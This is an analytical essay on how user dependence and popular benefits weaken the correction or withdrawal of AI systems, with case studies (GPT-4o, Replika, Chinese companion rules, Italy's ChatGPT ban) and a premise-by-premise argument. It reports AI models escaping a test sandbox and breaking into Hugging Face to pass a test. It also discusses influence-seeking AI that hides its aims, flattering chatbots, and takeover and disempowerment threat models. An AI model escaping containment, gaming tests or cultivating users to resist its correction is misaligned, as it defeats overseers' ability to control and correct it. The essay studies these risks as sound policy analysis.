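Lawsuits may also have influenced the decision. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents people suing OpenAI over GPT-4o, called it "no coincidence" that the retirement announcement came one day before a California judge allowed thirteen lawsuits to be joined. But the group has an interest in presenting the retirement as an admission of guilt, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the lawsuits played a part.

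Both safety and cost seem to have influenced OpenAI's decision to retire the model. The company restored it for subscribers in August and kept selling it to programmers after February, which is hard to explain if safety was the only concern. Officials also talked about harm in private, which they would have had little reason to do if cost was the only concern. The retirement shows that a company can withdraw a product its users love, but not that it will do so for safety's sake while the product is still widely used and profitable.

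### What the protesters objected to

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13 percent showed that the writer depended on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its loss without notice "a huge blow to business". About 27 percent showed emotional attachment, and 6 percent showed both. One user had named the companion Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". More than half of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

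Lai thinks the way OpenAI removed GPT-4o turned private grief into a campaign about users' rights. The explanation relies on reactance, the tendency to value a freedom more once someone has taken it away, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. Loss aversion is similar but doesn't depend on who caused the loss, so a loss-averse user would be just as unhappy if a fire had destroyed the only copy of the model. Reactance depends on having someone to resist, so it should be weaker after an accident or a change that users could make at their own pace.

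To test this, Lai searched each post for particular words and phrases and scored it from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice. Posts with coercive terms such as "forced" and "imposed" scored 3. Lai then looked for demands about rights, consent or having a say, and separately for the language of grief and betrayal.

| Language about lost choice | Posts | Share with rights-based protest | Share with grief or betrayal |
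|---|---|---|---|
| None or slight | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Rights-based protest was more than three times as common in the posts with coercive language, and grief was not, as reactance would predict. But only 16 of the 31 posts with coercive language (51.6 percent) contained rights-based protest. Just 381 accounts wrote the collection, so a few prolific users could have written most of those 16. People who argue about rights also tend to use words like "forced", whatever made them angry. Lai presents the result as suggestive, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger reading.

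Wu's August 2026 study covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting peaked around the February retirement, so the protest was larger when OpenAI ignored it than when OpenAI gave in. Reactance to a sudden removal can't easily explain this, since users had two weeks' notice the second time. They may have protested more because they expected this removal to be final, or because the campaign was better organised by then.

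Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style and the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent. Of the posts that made a demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent called for access to the model, and only 1 percent called for compensation or a similar remedy. OpenAI could have met some of these demands without keeping GPT-4o. But about a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to measures such as switching sensitive chats to another model, and dropping those measures would have undone a correction.

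These percentages are rough. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts into categories, and has so far checked only how it categorized the reasons, using one human coder and a sample of 200 posts. People who post under a protest hashtag are the most committed users, so we can't infer from either study how a typical subscriber felt.

### Whether later models were less empathetic

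Many protesters said the newer models were cold or had lost their empathy. In March 2026, Keeman and Keeman tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each script five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

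| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing that someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. The gaps were much larger in some conversations than on average. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for safe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

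If these results are right, the protesters were defending a model with a serious fault that they would have had trouble noticing. A person in crisis can't easily tell that a chatbot has missed the signs, and someone who is not in crisis never sees the failure. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered the best ones and took them as typical. This is a guess, since they didn't ask any users.

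The test doesn't prove the protesters wrong, though. They were complaining about GPT-5 and later GPT-5.2 inside ChatGPT, and Keeman and Keeman tested neither. The scripted users had no history with the model, whereas many protesters missed shared jokes and habits that had built up over months. Every model was also instructed to be warm, which may have hidden a difference in their default warmth. The judge was EmpathyC, a product of the first author's company, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human experts. Users who say a model has lost its empathy may also be noticing a real change but using the wrong word for it.

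### China's rules on AI companions

OpenAI made its decisions alone, but in China the pressure came from the state. On 10 April 2026, five government agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer lasting emotional interaction. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, forbid companies from inducing emotional dependence and from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. They also cover notice before a service ends and users' ability to copy their data.

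*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies responded very differently. Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen, all general-purpose chatbots, removed the feature that let people create and talk to their own characters. Doubao's users could still read and save their old conversations until 15 October, while Alibaba told Qianwen's users to save everything before the shutdown. Apps that specialise in companions stayed open with new restrictions. Maoxiang, also from ByteDance, blocked interaction in its minors' mode and introduced reminders after two hours. Xingye closed its minors' mode from 10 pm to 6 am.

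Yuan and colleagues warn that the timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the shutdowns. The rules didn't prescribe one way of withdrawing a service, and the specialist apps survived, which suggests that companies had some choice. The big chatbots probably dropped their characters to avoid the legal risk because the characters were only a side feature, whereas Maoxiang and Xingye had little else to offer. If so, even a milder rule can lead a company to withdraw a service when the company has little to lose.

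The researchers read 89 discussions on the social network RedNote, with about 3,400 comments and replies, to see how users reacted. Many people moved their companions to other services by copying over descriptions, instructions and old conversations. Some felt that the companion had come back, but others found that it no longer remembered their past or spoke the same way, and one described the move as losing a lover for a second time. Running a model at home offered more control but required a suitable computer and some skill.

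Users also argued about whom to blame. Doubao's notice had directed them to Maoxiang, and some suspected that ByteDance was using the rules as an excuse to move them to another of its products. They called for a boycott and bad reviews of Maoxiang. Maoxiang's users objected that this would put their own companions at risk. People were willing to act but disagreed about the target, so this was not Olson's problem.

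Many users in these discussions accepted the idea of regulation. They suggested age checks, fees, time reminders and stronger protection for children, as long as adults could keep the companions they had. The surviving apps did something similar. People can therefore oppose a withdrawal without rejecting the concern behind it.

None of this appears to have brought Doubao's characters back by 10 August, when the study ended. The researchers couldn't tell whether officials had paid any attention. Their sample also has gaps, because 31 of the 120 posts they had selected were no longer public when they collected the discussions.

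### Replika's erotic role-play

Replika, an American app, has sold AI companions since 2017. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. At about the same time, the companions began refusing erotic role-play worldwide, though some users had paid for it. The order may have prompted the change, but it applied only to Italy, so the company must have had further reasons to restrict the app everywhere.

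The restriction left most of Replika intact, and users kept their accounts and their companions' names. But many felt that their companion had died or become someone else, as if it had been withdrawn completely. In a Harvard Business School study that Keeman and Keeman describe, Replika users reported more satisfaction with their companion than with any human relationship except close family, and about 37 percent called it a partner.

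In late March the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, but it did not give newer customers that choice. The compromise was shrewd for the company because it gave in to the users who felt a loss and kept the restriction for those who had never had the feature. But existing users were also the most likely to have become dependent, so the compromise gave the least protection to the people the Italian regulator was most worried about.

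### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

The same Italian authority issued an order against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, four months after its launch. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on people's personal data, had not told them about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the regulator's decision disproportionate. In April the authority set out conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI gave people more information, added an age check and a way to object to the use of their data, and restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April.

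The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's block on ChatGPT to study how much people had come to depend on it. They compared more than 8,000 professional users of the programming site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Searches for tools to get around internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The programmers probably lost a day or two finding a way back to ChatGPT.

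But Kreitmeir and Raschky got a different result when they repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first result therefore doesn't prove that everyone suffered. Some people may have relied on ChatGPT without gaining much from it, at least in the short run.

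OpenAI wanted to operate openly in Italy, so it had a reason to make the changes. This gave the authority power over the company even if it couldn't stop every programmer who disguised his location.

Employers have less control over AI tools that their staff use without approval. A 2025 survey led by the University of Melbourne, with the consulting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had broken their employer's rules on it, for example by putting sensitive company information into public chatbots. The figure includes misuse of approved tools, and KPMG benefits if companies worry about this because it sells advice on managing AI. Still, the survey suggests that many workers will quietly ignore a ban on a tool that saves them time. Complaining would reveal that they had been using the tool, so they are unlikely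 to campaign against the ban as Uber's riders would, and a manager could easily mistake their silence for obedience.

### Which corrections lasted

| Case | Who decided | Substitute | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5, which many users rejected | None | Back within days for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | Newer models with adjustable warmth | Two weeks | Still retired from ChatGPT eight months later |
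| Doubao's characters, July 2026 | ByteDance, under new national rules | Specialist apps such as Maoxiang | Just under two weeks | No sign of a return by 10 August |
| Replika's erotic role-play, 2023 | Replika's maker, after pressure from Italy | None within the app | None | Back within two months for earlier users |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | Other chatbots, or a disguised location | Almost none | Back within a month, with changes |

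The two withdrawals that lasted both came with notice, but the notice may not be why they lasted. Two weeks is a short time to replace a companion or rebuild a way of working, and a company that announces a date in advance has probably already decided to put up with the complaints. GPT-4o's users also had six months' warning in practice, because Altman had told them in August that OpenAI would eventually withdraw the model. Most of them moved to newer models in that time, and the remaining group was small enough for OpenAI to disappoint. The delay made the correction easier, but it also left subscribers with a model that OpenAI's own officials considered hard to make safe.

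The availability of substitutes doesn't explain the results very well either. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o, and Doubao's users could switch to Maoxiang, but people who loved a particular companion often didn't accept a replacement. Another chatbot was probably good enough for a programmer who wanted working code.

OpenAI and Replika's maker both reversed their own decisions within weeks for customers who were already paying or had joined early. By contrast, neither government dropped its demands because users were upset. Italy lifted its order after OpenAI had made changes, and those changes, a milder correction than withdrawal, remained. On this evidence, popular benefits most weaken the will to correct a technology when the organisation that must make the correction earns money from the people who would lose by it. But five well-publicised cases are too few to establish a rule, and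 OpenAI is also an exception, since it retired GPT-4o in 2026 despite objections from paying users.

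## The argument that benefits will weaken the correction of AI, premise by premise

The AI systems that people have fought to keep so far were mostly chatbots and companions. AI companies hope to build systems that do far more. If one of those turned out to have a serious flaw, its users would have much more to lose from a correction. The argument that benefits will then weaken the will to correct has five premises:

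1. A misaligned AI system can deliver large, visible benefits before it does visible harm.
2. People who gain from it will oppose its withdrawal.
3. Their opposition will change what developers and governments do.
4. Nobody will be able to remove the flaw and keep the benefit.
5. Delay makes correction harder.

If all five premises are true, a misaligned system could stay in use long after people had good reason to withdraw it, even if everyone acted in good faith and the system didn't resist.

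Officials at Britain's foreign office asked the AI researcher Oly Sourbut whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. The answer, in *Can’t we just unplug it?*, lists six properties that make a system hard to shut down.

| Factor | Why it makes shutdown harder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system becomes powerful before anyone can react | Flash floods |
| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices its power or its harmful aims in time | Coups that involve treachery |
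| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | The internet |
| Dependence | Shutting it down would damage other things people value | Large banks |
| Defence | It can act against people who try to shut it down | Militaries |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Computer viruses |

The five premises are mainly about dependence, which Sourbut expected to cause trouble sooner than the other factors. Sourbut thought emotional dependence might create as much resistance as economic dependence, and warned against letting people come to see AI systems as friends or partners. People who ask "can't we just unplug it?" also overlook that some of that "we" will depend on the system for their livelihood.

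### Benefits that arrive before the harm

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a slow catastrophe that looks like success for years. Machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure, so it is better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. A police force might use AI to catch more burglars at first, and later to discourage people from reporting burglaries. The published figures would improve throughout. Christiano expects informed people to disagree honestly about whether anything is wrong, because "people really will be getting richer for a while".

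He also describes a more dangerous kind of system, one that seeks influence for its own sake. It would do well in training because good results would bring it influence, and early on it would make itself useful and look harmless.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Governments and economies serve people reasonably well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. If AI does the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to serve its citizens. Trouble in one area then spreads to others, because AI companies can use their wealth to influence politics and culture. People might still grow richer through shares or government payments, and their rising incomes would hide their shrinking influence over the economy.

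The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes two objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The first is that even if wages disappear, people will still own the companies and the computers. He therefore expects a small number of rich people and officials to gain power, rather than everyone losing it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

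His other objection applies more directly to the first premise. Developers will set millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment itself. If those systems are fairly well aligned, they should help fix the remaining problems. If they are badly misaligned, they may sabotage the work, and the danger is then an ordinary AI takeover. Being useful but slightly wrong may therefore be an unstable state for a system, one that would not last for decades.

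The first premise is only that benefits *can* come before visible harm, and ordinary chatbots already show this on a small scale. People in experiments liked flattering chatbots even though the flattery made them less willing to apologise to others. Davidson's argument gives some reason to doubt that a far more capable system could keep providing benefits for long while its harms stayed hidden. But the argument depends on flawed systems being good at finding flaws like their own, which nobody has shown.

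### Who would defend a flawed system

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes a hypothetical hospital where AI raises the number of lives saved from 100 a week to 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a number everyone had once accepted, but it would now be letting 100 people die each week whom it knew how to save. Loss aversion isn't needed to explain why their families would object, and they would have a very good case.

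Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects a wider group of defenders, whom he calls "AI-loyalists", including employees and suppliers of AI companies and anyone else whose living depends on the technology. He also expects an opposing group of people who have lost work or control over their lives, and he criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing the public as mostly passive. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the people AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did. American screenwriters, for example, demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike.

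Public opinion in 2026 supports Jedlička on this point. More than a billion people use AI, yet in an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of US adults said it was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, a 32-country Ipsos survey found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, who were more nervous.

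These polls don't show that Americans would give up the AI they use. Someone can ask a chatbot for help every morning and still want the industry to slow down, just as many people in Austin probably wanted both Uber and fingerprint checks. The AP-NORC question was about the pace of development, and slowing development wouldn't take away anything users already have. Pollsters could test this better by asking people whether they would accept losing a particular service for a month while its developer investigated a possible danger.

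The billion users are also spread across several companies' products, so they would not all defend any one model, and MIRI points out that AI itself makes it easier to switch between systems. GPT-4o's retirement deeply upset a small group, but most users had already stopped using it. The second premise is therefore strong if the correction would remove every system of a certain kind, or one that a hospital can't replace, but much weaker if it would remove one of several similar models.

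### Whether opposition changes decisions

When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity across the country for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so President Hoover led a one-minute voluntary dimming of the lights instead. MIRI uses the story to argue that "we can just shut it down" is possible only in theory. A threat to everyone's life would be a much stronger reason for a shutdown than a tribute to an inventor, but people would first have to agree that the threat was real, and those with the most to lose from a shutdown would have a motive to doubt it.

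Governments and companies may also hold back from correcting AI for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to those that don't, and Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. A government that fears a rival country would hesitate to withdraw a useful system even if no users complained. Observers could easily blame popular benefits for a decision driven by competition.

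Developers have sometimes reversed decisions after users objected, as OpenAI did when it brought back GPT-4o in 2025. There is less evidence about governments, partly because none has yet tried to withdraw a leading AI system that most of its citizens use. Italy came closest when it restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and it kept its conditions for lifting the restriction.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security weaknesses. The models escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, largely to find ways to pass the test. Nobody had authorised this, and no member of the public benefited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

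An unreleased research model drove most of the attack. In its first statement on the incident, updated a week later, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were using, had also taken part in the attack but stayed available.

We would expect this pattern if a product's usefulness protects it. But OpenAI had other reasons to treat the two models differently. The unreleased model had done far more of the damage. OpenAI had also switched off many of GPT-5.6 Sol's usual safeguards for the test. It later found that the protections it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same kind of test.

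OpenAI also paused parts of its training for two weeks, its first such pause over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It did so partly because of a separate finding that another unreleased model, Astra, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, for which OpenAI's policy required a pause. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold after the two weeks, and the new security measures added about 20 percent to the computing needed for some training. By December, OpenAI had publicly released a version of Astra.

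OpenAI therefore made real sacrifices, but none that would take a service away from customers. It paused training but kept working on its products throughout. People don't protest the delay of a model they have never used, so the pause was probably the easiest strong correction the company could have chosen.

We can't tell from this whether OpenAI would have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol if that model had been the main attacker. A similar attack by a popular model with its normal safeguards on would be a clearer case. If the developer kept that model running during the investigation, after immediately shutting down an unreleased one for the same conduct, the popular model's usefulness would be the most likely explanation.

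The political response was critical of OpenAI but slow. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. Bernie Sanders, an independent, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. California sued OpenAI in November. But ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) notes that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and that even narrow bills have failed. One of the stalled bills would protect children online, so fear of annoying AI's users can't fully explain Congress's reluctance.

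The third premise has fair support where developers depend on paying customers, but for governments it is mostly a guess. In the United States, 64 percent of adults say that AI is moving too fast, so politicians have little reason to think that a majority would punish them for slowing it down. If they still don't act, rivalry with China or the kind of lobbying behind "challenger capture" may explain it better than popular benefits do.

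### Removing the flaw and keeping the benefit

The argument depends on its fourth premise, that developers can't remove the flaw and keep the benefit. If they could, users would have no reason to oppose the correction.

MIRI gives the example of two investment firms with equally good AI advisers. One has a team study each recommendation until people understand it. The other follows the advice immediately and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm earns much more. Its extra profit comes from its lack of oversight, which is also dangerous, so restoring oversight would mean giving up some of that profit.

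Sharma and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary work. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants make these teams more efficient but also shift the values reflected in the teams' work, the teams can still win customers, and a growing amount of important work will reflect values that people wouldn't have chosen.

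Christiano adds that influence-seeking may be hard to train away. A developer who gives more responsibility to systems that seem honest also rewards systems for seeming honest. Unless the tests are very good, the developer can't be sure whether a system that passes them is honest or only seems to be.

The results from OpenAI's investigation suggest the opposite. The same model became far less dangerous inside the system that customers use, and most customers would never notice the difference. Competition may also help. If one company's AI secretly serves its own purpose in ways that harm users, a rival can try to sell one that doesn't, and users who find out will want to switch.

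A hundredfold improvement may still be too little, though. Suppose safeguards cut the rate of attempted break-ins from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 100,000. A company whose agents carry out ten million such tasks a day would still face 100 attempts daily. OpenAI also measured the improvement on a kind of misconduct it already knew about, and tests like this may miss a flaw that stays hidden.

The fourth premise is false as a general claim, because developers have fixed many flaws without users losing anything they cared about. It is true of flattery for people who enjoy it, and it may be true of systems whose main advantage is acting too quickly or in too complex a way for people to check. How serious the whole argument is depends mostly on how many important AI systems turn out to fit the premise.

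### Whether waiting makes it worse

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that has handed its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Eventually, he said, nobody could reverse the change because almost all of the "people" doing anything wouldn't want it reversed.

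Alternatives can start to disappear long before that. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if companies expect AI to take over a job soon, they have less reason to train anyone to do it, and young people have less reason to learn it. A hospital that wanted to go back to human radiologists after ten years might find that few were left.

Davidson draws the opposite conclusion from the slowness of the change. He thinks people should prepare now for a sudden takeover, which would leave no time to react, but he suggests leaving most of the work on a gradual loss of control until later. Once a gradual loss begins, he expects that we will understand the problem much better and have better AI to help with it, and that people who are losing out will have strong reasons to act.

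He could still be right even if costs rise. Suppose that withdrawing a system costs 100 today, and there is a 10 percent chance that it has a dangerous flaw. In five years we will know whether it does, but withdrawal will cost 200. If the system does no harm in the meantime, waiting is clearly better, because a 10 percent chance of paying 200 is an expected cost of 20, compared with 100 for withdrawing it now.

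Now add a chance, p, that dependence grows so much during those five years that nobody can withdraw the system at all. If it is flawed, it then does damage worth 10,000. The expected cost of waiting becomes

0.1 × [(1 − p) × 200 + p × 10,000] = 20 + 980p

This exceeds 100 once p is above about 8 percent. Davidson and Christiano could agree that correction gets harder every year and still disagree about what to do, because that depends mainly on how likely correction is to become impossible.

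The evidence from existing systems is mixed. Waiting helped correction with GPT-4o, whose users had alternatives, and with Uber in New York, where the harm to drivers had become obvious. It should make correction harder when people lose skills and substitutes while the harm stays hidden. The fifth premise therefore holds under those conditions but not in general. Small early failures may improve the odds of correction by alerting people, but Christiano worries that if developers promptly fix every small failure, there may never be a medium-sized one that frightens people into doing more.

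### Accepting imperfect AI

Even if all five premises hold, leaving a flawed system in place isn't always a mistake. Some people who expect humans to lose control gradually still want AI to develop quickly. They doubt perfect alignment is possible, and they think cheap labour and faster progress would be worth a good deal of imperfection. People already accept employees, governments and companies whose goals differ from their own.

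Davidson thinks refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a review of the subject, cites a proposal by Vacek that people should want considerable but limited control over AI. On these views, the will to correct AI could also be too strong.

Whether the bargain is reasonable depends partly on whether people give up a share of resources once or keep losing more. If AI systems took a tenth of the world's resources for their own purposes and then stopped, people would keep 90 percent for good. If people's share shrank by 1 percent a year, they would also have about 90 percent after ten years, but only 37 percent after a century. The two futures look almost the same for the first decade, which is when people would be deciding whether to accept the bargain.

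They would also be deciding for people who had never used the systems.

### Trading with AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the opposite worry about correction. They consider future AI systems that match humans, make long-term plans and have somewhat different goals from ours. In their view, a company's strongest incentive will be to switch off or reprogram such a system, because a replacement whose goals better match the company's is worth more. A system that expects this has a strong reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have a reason to act sooner still.

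They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Made-up numbers illustrate this, with the humans' result first in each cell and the AI system's second.

| | AI system stays peaceful | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

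If the AI system stays peaceful, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by staying peaceful. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for the AI system, so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI system could then trade a cancer cure for computing power, and each deal would leave both sides better off. Suppose peaceful trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, raising it from 3 to 8. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5, so neither side gains by breaking the peace. In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

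They don't think a right not to be shut down would be enough on its own. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable, and it would create no new wealth for them to share. Threatening AI systems with punishment wouldn't work well either, because a system that already expects people to switch it off has little more to fear.

The proposal depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can continue even if AI becomes better than people at everything, because an AI system may gain by leaving some tasks to humans and spending its own time on more valuable ones. This argument is less convincing if another copy of the system can do those tasks cheaply. They also list several ways conflict could still happen even with these rights.

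Salib and Goldstein's model assumes that companies will be eager to correct misaligned systems, whereas the five-premise argument assumes that popularity will hold them back. If it holds them back, AI systems have less to fear from people, which also makes violent conflict less likely. But people would be safer only because they had stopped trying to correct the system. Trade would also weaken the will to correct it, since everyone with a profitable contract would lose money if somebody switched the AI off. Their proposal may well make war less likely while making the AI harder to withdraw.

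### Where ride-hailing is a poor guide

The five premises owe much of their plausibility to companies like Uber, and AI differs from ride-hailing in at least four important ways.

A developer can change a hosted model, one that runs on its own computers, for everybody at once, whereas a city that banned Uber's unlicensed drivers had to find them on the street. This counts against the argument, because the developer can correct the model quickly and with little effort, and can do it in small steps that users barely notice. But the developer can also undo a correction easily, as OpenAI did when it quickly brought back GPT-4o.

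Published weights support the argument because nobody can recall them. Users who have their own copy have little reason to protest when the developer stops supporting the model, but they will resist a ban on open models, and some will have good reasons. After the July break-in, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* that an open Chinese model had helped to contain the attack just as the United States was considering a ban on such models.

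Unlike UberPop, AI has military and intelligence uses that states want. This mostly makes withdrawal harder, because a government may keep a flawed system for fear that a rival will keep its own. It may do so even if the public doesn't benefit from the system or know about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could shrink so subtly that nobody would notice until people had already given up their authority. But security fears can also strengthen the will to correct. Congress voted to force TikTok's sale despite its users' objections, and a government that came to see an AI system as a threat to itself might act just as quickly.

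The last difference is that an AI system could help to build its own constituency. Uber's staff had to write the messages that riders sent to officials, whereas a chatbot talks to each user separately and can learn what each one cares about. It wouldn't need a plan to protect itself, because training on users' approval already favours systems that people grow attached to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and that its own answers lead the user to stop. A test before launch might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but miss the influence the system would have a year later.

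This difference strengthens the argument, although the evidence that real systems build loyalty this way is still limited and the measured effects are small. It would also make public support much harder to interpret. A regulator who received 100,000 identical messages from an app could ask the company who wrote them. But if a chatbot had persuaded 100,000 people one at a time, each would write a different letter, and most would believe the idea was their own.

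## Ways to keep correction possible once people rely on a system

A flawed system is hard to shut down once people depend on it, so most precautions either stop people from depending on it too early or reduce what they lose when someone corrects it. These precautions also make mistaken corrections easier, and would have helped the FDA carry out its mistaken 1977 proposal to ban saccharin.

### Before release

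Under an approval rule, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has seen evidence that it is safe. The United States adopted such a rule for drugs in 1938. The year before, a company had sold a liquid medicine, mainly for children with throat infections, without testing whether it was poisonous. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), more than 100 people died while nearly all the FDA's inspectors and chemists tried to recover the shipments. The paper proposes a similar rule for the most capable AI models. Developers would need permission before training a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one.

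A regulator who refuses a product at this stage takes nothing away from anyone, because nobody uses it yet. The drawback is that approval can take months. California's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026) took from January to August to approve a request from the driverless taxi company Waymo, though Waymo added to the request in May. Regulators may also be too cautious, since people blame them more for approving something harmful than for delaying something good.

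The main objection to requiring approval for AI models is that nobody knows which tests would be enough. *Certified Safe* lists this among the biggest problems with its own proposal, along with companies using unapproved models internally. Requiring approval only at release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model that did most of the damage hadn't been released.

A regulator can also let a company start small, which limits how many people will object if the service has to stop. In California, a maker of driverless cars must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The state has also controlled where the cars may go, and until November 2025 it restricted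 Waymo's service in northern California to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

A small trial gives fewer people the benefit at first, and one objection is that it reveals little about rare harms. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. The company puts the reduction at 82 percent. These figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 per 50,000 miles. At that rate, a car as dangerous as a human driver would have about an 83 percent chance of finishing a 50,000-mile test without an injury crash, and a car twice as dangerous would still have a 69 percent chance.

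An official who wants to end a service normally has to start a fight. If the permission expires on a fixed date, the company has to win a renewal instead, as Uber did under its short London licences. The drawback is that neither the company nor its customers can plan far beyond that date.

But renewal can become a habit once enough people depend on a product. The European Union's pesticide approvals expire, but in 2022 the European Commission extended the one for the weedkiller glyphosate by a year because the safety review was late. The next year the member states couldn't agree on whether to renew it, so the Commission renewed it for ten years. That may have been the right decision, since the EU's food safety agency had found no critical concerns, but the expiry date didn't make withdrawal the easy option. TikTok's legal deadline in January 2025 had even less effect, because the president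 didn't enforce it.

### The Waymo restriction of November 2026

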